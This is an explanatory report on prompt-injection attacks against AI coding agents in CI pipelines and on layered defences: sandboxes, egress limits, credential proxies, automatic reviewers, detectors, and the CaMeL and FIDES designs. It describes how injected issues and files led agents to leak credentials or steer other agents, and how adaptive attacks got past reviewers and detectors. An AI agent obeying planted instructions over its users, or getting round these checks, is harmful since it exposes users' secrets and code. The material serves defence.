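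Opening a pull request is enough to activate an agent, as Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports, but this doesn't always expose credentials. GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from an outsider's copy of the project, so the attack on Claude's review tool works only where maintainers have overridden that default. Cline's workflow had no such protection because an issue started it, rather than a pull request. Guan's tests show that the attacks can work, but he gives no success rates and reports no use of them by real attackers.

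### The Black Hat findings

To test whether a vendor's example is safe to copy, Elad Meged of the security company Novee attacked agents in the public repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the settings those companies supplied. Novee presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

Underhill reports in *Black Hat 2026* (2026) that an issue in Anthropic's repository could lead to code execution on the pipeline's machine and the theft of GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches and assigned the problem CVE-2026-54316. Meged told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, 2026) that each patch closed the specific hole but also showed him where the boundary had moved and where to look next. In the last round, he still recovered secrets without connecting to a server of his own.

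Meged ran Gemini CLI with the configuration that Google's documentation recommended for pipelines that handle untrusted text. The tool failed to enforce one of the configured restrictions when it ran a command, which allowed credential theft. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity of 10.0 and changed which projects the tool trusts when it runs unattended. The change broke some existing workflows.

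The OpenAI finding involved two agents in a workflow for spotting duplicate issues. The first could write an AGENTS.md file in a folder that the second also used, and the second followed the file's instructions. NVIDIA's test with the same kind of file had required a malicious library, but here an issue filed by a stranger was enough. OpenAI separated the two stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. The published accounts describe control over the second agent but no specific theft of credentials, so headlines that group the three vendors together overstate this case.

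According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, though some of those projects may have few credentials worth stealing. Help Net Security's claim that any organization using these agents "out of the box" has the same exposure is therefore too broad. Novee has a commercial interest because it sells security testing, but other teams independently found related problems in Claude's GitHub tool. One of them, Microsoft (2026), reported in June that the tool could expose a pipeline's secrets when it read untrusted issues.

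Meged argues that the real flaws lay in how the harness combined its decisions, and that prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism. The harness might approve a command because it looks safe, then publish the output by default. Each decision can be reasonable alone, but together they can publish a password. This is a good argument for reviewing the whole workflow, since checking each command separately would miss the problem.

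He also criticizes companies for paying for such reports one bypass at a time, because each payment suggests that the matter is closed, even if the next bypass exploits the same design. He prefers Google's response, which described its fix as an update to the trust model.

### Repairing the pipeline

Cline's first fix was to remove the agent. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in a pipeline that reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Projects that want to keep an agent can limit what an issue containing a prompt injection can do in several ways.

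One defence is to restrict who can start the agent. Cline had chosen a setting that let anyone start it, and Cyber Security News' *Researchers Hack Google's Gemini CLI Through Prompt Injections in GitHub Actions* warns against the equivalent settings for Claude and Codex. The restriction has to work in every mode. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of Claude's GitHub tool checked whether a human account had started it, but another mode lacked the check and let attackers through. The restriction also doesn't help if a trusted maintainer starts the agent on a stranger's issue, as in the Copilot attack. And a project that wants automatic replies to the public can't limit the agent to its own staff.

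An agent that anyone can start should have read-only credentials and no shell. Khan recommends letting it read files and use only the GitHub commands it needs to sort issues. The project also has to limit what the agent can read. In *GitLost*, Levi describes how a crafted issue in a public repository made GitHub's workflow agent reveal data from the same organization's private repositories. The agent could not have revealed that data if it had been able to read only the public repository.

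Reading issues and publishing software should also be separate jobs, on separate machines with separate credentials. They shouldn't share a writable folder, because instructions left there by the first job can steer the second, as happened in OpenAI's repository. If the publishing job needs information from the agent, ordinary software can check it first. Most projects shouldn't need this, because there is rarely a good reason for a bug report to influence a release.

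Cline's jobs were separate in this sense, but they shared a cache. The company has since removed the cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. This makes each release a few minutes slower, which matters little for a step that may run once a day. Khan also advises publishing test versions under a different name and account, so that a stolen nightly token can't replace the version most people use.

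Cline no longer keeps a long-lived npm token. GitHub now confirms the publishing workflow's identity to npm, and each release carries a record of the source code and workflow that produced it. A token stolen in early February would not have worked on February 17 under this system. But an attacker who controls the publishing workflow while it runs might still publish through it, so the new system doesn't make the shared cache safe.

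GitHub could make some of these limits easier to apply. Techzine reports that GitHub's March 2026 roadmap includes secrets restricted to particular uses and a firewall for outgoing connections from Actions. The Copilot case suggests that the firewall alone won't be enough, because stolen data can also leave through the agent's permitted connection to GitHub.

A workflow that pastes an issue's text straight into a shell command is vulnerable even without an agent. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes attackers who posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on September 1. Each contained a hidden shell command, and the attack needed no language model. The security company Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases. Developers can fix this flaw much as they fix SQL injection,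 by passing the text to the script separately as a value.

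## Approvals, sandboxes, network limits and credentials

A developer can write a script that treats untrusted text as data, but an agent writes its own commands, so its user needs defenses that work even when a command is malicious. Some defenses check an action before it happens. Others let the program run but limit the files, networks and credentials it can reach.

The table below assumes that an injection has fully succeeded, so the attacker chooses everything the model writes. Egress control limits which network destinations a program may contact.

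| Boundary | What it checks | Who enforces it | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The action as the screen describes it | The user | Anything the user approves, including whatever an approved program does next |
| Command filter | The text of a command | The harness | Anything harmful that the filter doesn't recognize |
| Automatic reviewer | Whether an action seems safe | Another model | Anything the reviewer wrongly considers safe |
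| File limits | Each attempt to open or change a file | The operating system | Read and change whatever the limits allow |
| Egress control | The destination of each connection | The operating system, usually with a relay program | Send data to any allowed destination |
| Credentials kept outside the sandbox | Which requests may use a credential | A separate program | Use the credential for permitted requests, but not copy it |

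Approval prompts, filters and reviewers work only if a person or program recognizes that an action is harmful. File access limits, outbound network limits and separate credentials don't require the harm to be recognized, but they have to be narrow enough to be useful.

### Checks before an action

An approval prompt leaves the decision to the user, who may not read the prompt. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or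 more other prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the results, since it was replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check. But the drop during a session fits the familiar problem of habituation, in which people stop reading requests because nearly all are harmless. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts altogether.

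Approval prompts are more useful when they are rare. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, recommends asking for approval only when an action would break a sandbox's limits. It also recommends asking again each time such an action comes up, because an attacker may be able to exploit an approval that the harness has saved.

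Command filters have much the same weakness as PandasAI's generated-code filter. A 2026 survey by Adversa AI found weak command filters in 10 of 11 open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Even a filter that parses a command perfectly can't detect everything a permitted program, such as a test runner, will do once it starts.

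An automatic reviewer is a model that reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it. Unlike a person, it doesn't get tired. In the experiment, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, a far higher share than the testers blocked, and its rate didn't depend on how long the session had lasted. It still allowed about one in nine dangerous commands.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 indirect injections, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded against three current Claude models with the reviewer on. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it. The difference was larger in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. However, full access also removes Codex's sandbox, so the reviewer may not account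 for the whole difference.

In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute reported that they had misled the automatic reviewers in both Claude Code and Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* tells users to treat Cursor's own reviewer as a convenience, "not a security boundary". That is good advice for Claude Code's and Codex's reviewers too, because a reviewer can reduce the number of successful attacks but can't guarantee a limit on the damage.

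### How the operating system enforces a sandbox

A program can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which controls the disk, the memory and the network. A sandbox uses this to limit a command:

1. The harness starts the agent's command inside the sandbox, with rules about what it may read, change and contact.
2. The command asks the kernel for something, such as permission to edit a file.
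3. The kernel returns an error if the rules don't allow it.
4. If the command starts another program, that program gets the same rules.

The fourth step is the main advantage over a filter. NVIDIA points out that a harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't see or control the programs the command launches. The kernel still handles every request those programs make.

These limits don't cover anything that starts outside the sandbox. Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools, its hooks and any MCP servers on the same computer run outside it. Users who want one boundary around all of them have to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program. NVIDIA recommends running the entire editor this way.

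### Containers, virtual machines and WebAssembly

Sandboxes differ in how much of the host computer they share with the code inside.

| Type | How it separates the code | Does it share the host's kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux | The kernel restricts an ordinary process | Yes |
| Container, such as Docker | The process gets its own files and network settings | Yes |
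| Container with gVisor | A second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, handles the code's requests | Partly |
| Lightweight virtual machine, such as Firecracker or Kata Containers | The code gets virtual hardware and its own kernel | No |
| WebAssembly | A runtime lets the code call only the functions it provides | Yes, but the code can't make requests to it directly |

Process sandboxes and ordinary containers share the host's kernel, which has complete control of the machine. Hostile code running inside one may be able to exploit a kernel flaw and take over the host. NVIDIA therefore recommends running agents in virtual machines, and says the extra time this takes is often small compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

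WebAssembly is a compact program format that browsers and some servers can run. It suits small calculations and plug-ins. Developers have to prepare programs specially for it, so it can't easily replace the shell of a coding agent that needs to run whatever tools a project uses.

A separate kernel doesn't help if the developer shares too much with the virtual machine. Anthropic notes that code in any of these environments can still change a project folder that the developer has made writable. Most of the escapes Cohen and colleagues found relied on files written from inside a sandbox. A container also offers little protection if the code inside can control Docker, because that code can then gain access to the host.

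A virtual machine's extra protection matters most when a service runs code for many strangers. In the invoice example, without virtual machines, one customer's script could attack the kernel that protects everyone else's invoices. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users who must not share data. A developer working alone would probably gain more from sensible file and network limits than from moving from a container to a virtual machine.

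### File and network limits

In its January guidance, NVIDIA calls three limits mandatory for coding agents:

- no changes to files outside the project folder
- no changes to configuration files, wherever they are
- no connections except to approved destinations

Changing files outside the project is dangerous because the computer runs some of them automatically. If a command can edit the developer's shell startup file, the attacker's code can run outside the sandbox the next time the developer opens a terminal. Changing configuration files inside the project is dangerous for the same reason, as the attacks on Copilot, Cursor and Kiro showed. NVIDIA recommends that only the developer change these configuration files, by hand, and that the harness never ask for approval to change them.

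Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all protect some of these files in their sandboxes, including Git's hooks. They protect files that contain instructions for the agent less consistently. Claude Code's sandbox protects the project's skills folder, but Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists the folders for rules and skills as writable. The protected folders listed in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* don't cover an AGENTS.md file in the project's main folder, the kind of file that NVIDIA's malicious library wrote.

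NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the project but doesn't list this as mandatory. Many sandboxes allow these reads because programs need libraries and settings from elsewhere on the disk, so a sandboxed command can often read the developer's login keys.

Egress control usually depends on a proxy, a program that relays network traffic. In Claude Code's sandbox, a connection works roughly like this:

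1. The operating system gives the command no direct route to the network, only a connection to a proxy outside the sandbox.
2. The command asks the proxy to connect it to a named site.
3. The proxy compares the name with the lists of allowed and blocked domains. If the name is on neither list, the user or the automatic reviewer decides, unless the company has chosen to refuse all such requests.
4. The proxy looks up the site's address. It normally refuses to connect if the name leads back to the developer's own computer, or to the internal service that gives credentials to cloud machines.

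A program that doesn't know how to use the proxy can't connect at all. Address lookups need a limit too, because each lookup sends a name to another computer, and an attacker can put stolen data in that name. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a sandbox that sends all lookups through an internal service, which applies the same network rules.

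NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports that strict egress control prevented the company's security testers from connecting directly to an agent's machine. They had to do everything through the agent and restart the conversation when it began to refuse. Working this way made their attacks slower and less reliable, but didn't always stop them.

### One command under four settings

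Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up a project, and a planted instruction makes the agent run an attacker's command. The command tries to do three things:

- copy the developer's login key and the project's source code
- send both to the attacker's server
- add a line to the shell startup file that will run another program later

The file limits in this example resemble the defaults of several products. The command can read almost every file on the computer but can change only the project's ordinary files. The network limits block all destinations.

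| Setting | What it can read | What it can change | What it can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full user rights | The login key, the source code and the developer's other files | Any file the developer can change, including the startup file | Anything it has read, to any server |
| File limits only | The same files | The project's ordinary files | Anything it has read, to any server |
| Network limits only | The same files | Any file the developer can change, including the startup file | Nothing at first, but the planted program can send data later |
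| Both | The same files | The project's ordinary files | Nothing directly |

If the sandbox limits only file access, the attacker receives the login key immediately and may not need the startup file. Network limits alone block the first attempt to send the key, but the planted program can send it when the developer next opens a terminal, because the program then runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic makes the same argument for using both kinds of limit together.

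Even with both, the command can still insert a flaw into the source code or print the login key, which the harness then adds to the model's input. The attacker could then try to make the agent pass the key on through a tool that runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code's web-fetching tool, for example, follows its own permission rules rather than the sandbox's list of domains, so a company needs to restrict both the tool's permissions and the sandbox's domains. Blocking access to the login key is more reliable, because the agent can't pass on a key it never received.

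### Keeping credentials out of reach

Agents need credentials for tasks such as saving code to GitHub or reading a company database. Developers commonly supply these through environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts), as they do for ordinary software, to keep passwords out of files. NVIDIA considers this unsafe for agents because an agent with a shell can print its environment variables. Its testers also found credentials in Git repositories, settings files and command history.

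Egress control didn't fully protect those credentials. When the testers couldn't open a connection to the agent's machine, they often got the agent to show them credentials in the chat. The agent had access to the credentials, and the chat was a permitted outbound channel.

A safer design keeps the real credential in a separate program. Claude Code can do this for credentials that the user lists:

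1. The harness gives the sandboxed command a placeholder instead of the real credential.
2. The command includes the placeholder in a request to a service such as GitHub.
3. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks that the user has allowed the credential for that service.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential and sends the request.

The command never has the real credential, so it can't print the credential or send it to an attacker. The proxy has to decrypt the command's web traffic to insert the real one, and decryption requires an experimental setting. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so a password the user forgets to list remains readable.

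Codex's cloud version makes credentials available while it sets up the project, then deletes them before the agent starts. By default, the agent then works without internet access. This protects the credentials from an injected agent, but a malicious library could still steal them during setup, when the network is available. Anthropic's cloud sessions instead keep the user's GitHub token in a separate proxy and give the agent a more limited credential.

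An attacker who controls the model can still misuse a credential without seeing it. If a token allows its holder to publish software, a hijacked agent may be able to publish a malicious version through the proxy. NVIDIA therefore also recommends tokens that cover only the current task and expire soon afterwards.

### What NVIDIA's testers kept finding

The July guidance draws on six months of assessments, which covered tools from simple coding assistants to agents that run all the time. Most of the agents were connected to a chat system. When the testers could exploit an agent, they usually found some of the same four problems:

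- People who shouldn't have had access could use the agent. Several agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network.
- The agent had tools that could run any code.
- Nothing limited its network connections.
- It could read its credentials as plain text.

NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how often each problem occurred. The list is still useful because every problem on it has a known remedy that doesn't require improving the model.

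NVIDIA puts access control first among its recommendations, which makes sense for the chat agents it tested, where an attacker could type a request directly. Access control does less against a malicious document, because an authorized employee gives the agent the document. An agent that reads outside files needs the other three remedies even if only one trusted person can use it.

The most common defense the testers encountered was an instruction to the model to avoid risky behavior, sometimes with a second model checking the results. They routinely got past both. They say newer models are harder to manipulate, but that someone with enough time and skill can still subvert nearly all of them. NVIDIA recommends its own sandbox product, OpenShell, but lists Docker and virtual machines as alternatives.

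The July guidance also covers software installation, which coding agents do often. Installing a package can run code, as it did in the attack on Cline's pipeline. NVIDIA recommends allowing packages only from repositories that the company has checked, and blocking installation from arbitrary web addresses by default.

### Default settings in three agents

Most people never change a product's default settings, so the defaults matter more than the full list of features. The table compares the documented defaults for agents running on a developer's own computer. The details for Cursor come mainly from Cursor's *Run Modes*.

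| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No | Yes | Yes, for shell commands that can run in it |
| Where can a sandboxed command write? | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders | The project and temporary folders |
| Can it read files outside the project? | Yes, with a few exceptions | The default limits cover writing, and users can add rules against reading | Yes |
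| Which sites can it contact? | None until someone approves them | None | A built-in list of common developer sites |
| Who reviews an action outside the limits? | An automatic reviewer on most individual and team plans | The user | An automatic reviewer |

Codex has the strictest defaults of the three. It limits file and network access without any setup, and the user has to approve exceptions. The limits also apply to programs that a command starts, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

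Claude Code relies much more on its model and reviewer. Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, but left the sandbox off. A command that the reviewer wrongly allows therefore runs with all the developer's rights. The reviewer may well be better than a tired user, but it doesn't limit the damage from its own mistakes. Anthropic says the reviewer isn't an isolation boundary and that isolation still adds protection when nobody is watching.

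Turning on Claude Code's sandbox doesn't guarantee that every command will run inside it. By default, the agent can ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside Windows Subsystem for Linux. Companies can use central settings to forbid these retries and to prevent Claude Code from starting without the sandbox. They should probably do both, because people can easily miss that the sandbox is off.

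Cursor falls between the other two. It uses a sandbox by default but allows connections to a long list of sites, including GitHub and several Google domains. Developers get fewer interruptions during installations, but a hijacked command has more places to send data. On October 1, 2026, Cursor added a stricter mode, off by default, that asks before the agent reads files outside the project.

These settings change often, and a company's administrators may have overridden them. Anthropic's documentation includes a short test in which the user asks the agent to try something the sandbox should block. Running such a test after each update is more reliable than assuming that the previous settings still apply.

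### What isolation can't prevent

An allowed destination can still receive stolen data, as GitHub did in the Copilot attack. Anthropic warns about allowing broad domains such as github.com. A narrower list of allowed domains helps, and so does a credential that can write to only one project.

Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the site but not the contents of encrypted traffic, unless a company adds its own inspection. OpenAI says Codex's checks reduce the risk from one known way of misdirecting a connection but don't eliminate it, and recommends additional network controls when an attacker may control the address records. In its own offices, OpenAI allows Codex to reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

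Isolation also makes some ordinary work harder. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't work and most database programs can't connect. Codex can't download a library until someone allows network access. Course slides from UT Austin include a sample Codex configuration that turns network access on, with a note that installations fail without it.

Developers respond to such problems by adding exceptions, which can undo much of the protection. In Claude Code, an exempted command runs with the developer's full rights. Anthropic suggests first trying a smaller exception, such as access to one more folder or site, which takes longer to set up but keeps the command inside the sandbox.

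A sandbox that stays in use for months may collect passwords, private code and downloaded programs from earlier projects, and a later attacker could use them. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding the existing one on a schedule, perhaps weekly for a virtual machine.

A sandbox limits what code can do while running inside it, but doesn't check whether the code an agent writes is safe to run elsewhere. An agent compromised by prompt injection could add a hidden flaw to a payment program without breaking any file or network rule, since editing that program is its job. The flaw takes effect when a developer runs the program outside the sandbox or releases it to customers. Someone has to review the change before it leaves the sandbox, or the company has to limit what untrusted text can influence before the agent writes anything.

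## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Developers can limit what untrusted text makes an agent do in two ways. They can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the text, by training it or by screening what it reads. They can also design the system so that the model can't trigger a dangerous action even if it follows those instructions. The first approach suits almost any product and improved a great deal in 2026, but it only makes attacks less likely to succeed. The second can rule out some attacks completely, but it usually means the agent can no longer do some tasks.

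### Training models to rank instructions

Models learn to respect the role rankings described at the start by training on examples that contain planted instructions. They learn to ignore those instructions and finish the user's task, treating documents and tool results as information rather than commands.

A fixed set of examples covers only attacks that someone has already thought of, so OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranked instructions.

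Sol had a much larger gap between the two kinds of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. This is probably because a direct attack openly conflicts with the developer's instructions, whereas an indirect one is inside a document that the user wants the model to use. Code execution through a poisoned file depends on an indirect attack, so a near-perfect score on ranking instructions is weak evidence that a model will resist it.

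GPT-Red also supplies the attacks in these tests. The scores may therefore partly measure how well Astra has learned to resist that particular attacker.

### Screening text before the model reads it

An injection detector is a separate model, often a small one, that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The application can withhold flagged documents from the main model. Companies like detectors because they can add one without retraining anything. Huang and colleagues list such a classifier among Claude Desktop's defenses, where it scans incoming data for text that resembles a command.

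Malicious commands are hard to detect because ordinary documents contain commands too. A project's setup notes tell the reader to install one package and run another, and a hostile version may differ only in which package it names. A detector strict enough to catch the hostile version would also block many genuine setup notes.

Other defenses change the model's input without blocking anything. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

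### Injection rates in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions. Their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the US and UK. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks selected from competitions up to April 2026.

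The table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. The Anthropic figures come from the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Anthropic's card, July 2026 | OpenAI's card, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
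| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

Sol appears in both cards with different results, so the two companies can't have tested in exactly the same way. Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better than Astra, but the results don't show that it is four times as resistant. The models' ranking can also change with the test. OpenAI's indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against the other two GPT-5.6 models than against Sol, while Anthropic rates those two as less robust than Sol.

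The success of an attack also depends on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the same model operated a graphical interface. Coding environments aren't always safer, though. VentureBeat also reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and that Anthropic's safeguards reduced this rate to 2.09%.

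The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test of 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded. The result is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, it would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A low success rate may not protect a company from someone who can try many times. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and doesn't depend on the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

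$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model follows the instructions in 1% of malicious invoices ($p = 0.01$) and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($P = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$).

Real attempts depend on one another. The table applies the formula to published single-attempt rates and compares its predictions with testers' measurements. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

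| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

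The formula predicts too many successes in every row, probably mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, if attacks always succeeded in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99, the average success rate would be 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. Less extreme differences also make the formula predict too many successes, because extra attempts add little in a scenario where the attacker has already succeeded.

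If an attacker learns from each failure, the risk is higher than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. The formula therefore helps explain why a 1% rate isn't negligible, but a developer who wants to know the risk after 100 attempts has to test 100 attempts. An attacker may be able to make that many with little work, because a single poisoned web page creates a new attempt each time an agent reads it.

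### Attacks designed for a particular defense

Gray Swan's selected attacks are a fixed set, so they can't adapt to a new model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that such tests can make a weak defense look strong. They took 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success, and designed new attacks against each. Ten of the defenses were against prompt injection and two were against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its own rules.

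In the automated attacks, a program proposed several versions of the hostile text, tried them on the protected model, scored the results and used the best versions to produce the next ones. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defenses by hand.

Most of the 12 defenses failed more than 90% of the time. The table shows results for eight of them. Several of these results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office tasks, such as rescheduling a meeting, and plants injections in the data they read.

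| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Mark or repeat trusted text | Above 95%, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96%, compared with 2% for fixed attacks |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
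| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |

The successful injections often looked like office procedure. In one, a supposed company policy required deleting a tracking file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting. A detector without access to the company's actual policies is unlikely to recognize this as hostile.

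In a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared the automated search with human participants, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. One success by any participant was enough for a scenario to count, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant would have succeeded.

These attackers had advantages that a real one might lack. They had a lot of computing power, and their search against detectors used each detector's confidence score. An outsider who emails an invoice to a company may never learn what happened to it. But an attacker can often buy the same product and practice on it first, so secrecy is not a reliable defense.

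The models behind these defenses are also old by now, so the study can't show how Opus 5 or Astra would hold up against the same effort. Their scores of 2.0% and 8.5% apply to attacks collected in advance, though, and the study shows that someone who tailors an attack to one product could do considerably better. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

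### Splitting the agent into two models

One defence is to assume that the model reading untrusted text will follow any instructions in it, and to give that model no way to take dangerous actions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an early version with two models. A privileged model plans and requests tool calls but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes information between them.

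If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as variable 1.
2. The controller fetches the email but reports back only that variable 1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of variable 1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its summary as variable 2.
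5. The privileged model tells the controller to show variable 2 to the user.

If the email contains an order to delete every message, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it can only produce text. The privileged model never reads the order. Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model may pass the privileged model a choice from a fixed list, because the controller can check that the choice is on the list.

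He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The summary can also still mislead its reader, perhaps by persuading them to paste private data into a website.

A more technical flaw emerged two years later. An attacker can change a value that a plan uses without changing the plan itself. Suppose a user says, "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting," and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sound plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the controller then sends the document there.

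### One task through CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, keeps the two models and also tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it closes the gap. With the same request about Bob, and an attacker's text in the meeting notes, it would go roughly as follows:

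1. **Plan.** The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. **Quarantined reading.** CaMeL's interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, gives the notes to the quarantined model and requires an email address in return. The model obeys the attacker and returns the wrong one. It passes the format check because it is a valid address.
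3. **Labels.** The interpreter stores the address with a record that it came from the notes. The document has its own label, which lists who may read it.
4. **Policy check.** Before the interpreter sends anything, it gives the request and the labels to a policy, which is ordinary code. The attacker isn't a permitted reader, so the policy refuses, or the system asks the user to decide.

The attack fails even though a model followed the injected instruction. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system that builds on CaMeL, explains that the injection can change a variable's value but can't send instructions back to the planning model. More persuasive wording doesn't help the attacker, because the policy never interprets it.

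This protection depends on the right policy. If the policy allowed the agent to send a document to any address in the notes, the document would still reach the attacker even if the labels were accurate.

### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system developed at Microsoft. Information-flow control is an older security method that labels data and restricts where data with each label may go. CaMeL's privileged model writes a program for the whole task, while FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time.

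FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If a new file combines data $x$ and $y$, only people allowed to read both may read it:

$$R_{xy} = R_x \cap R_y$$

Suppose an accountant and a manager may read an invoice, and the manager and a personnel officer may read a salary list. Only the manager may then read a report that uses both documents.

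Two policies then determine which tool calls can go ahead. The first requires any action with real consequences to come from trusted data, and the second allows a tool to send data only to people permitted to read it. A developer can apply the first policy to only some parts of a tool call. For example, an agent might take the text of a message from a website, as long as the decision to send it and the choice of recipient come from the user.

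An ordinary agent would soon be stuck under these rules, because reading one untrusted email makes everything it writes afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this in three steps:

1. When a tool returns data that would change the label of the model's input, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
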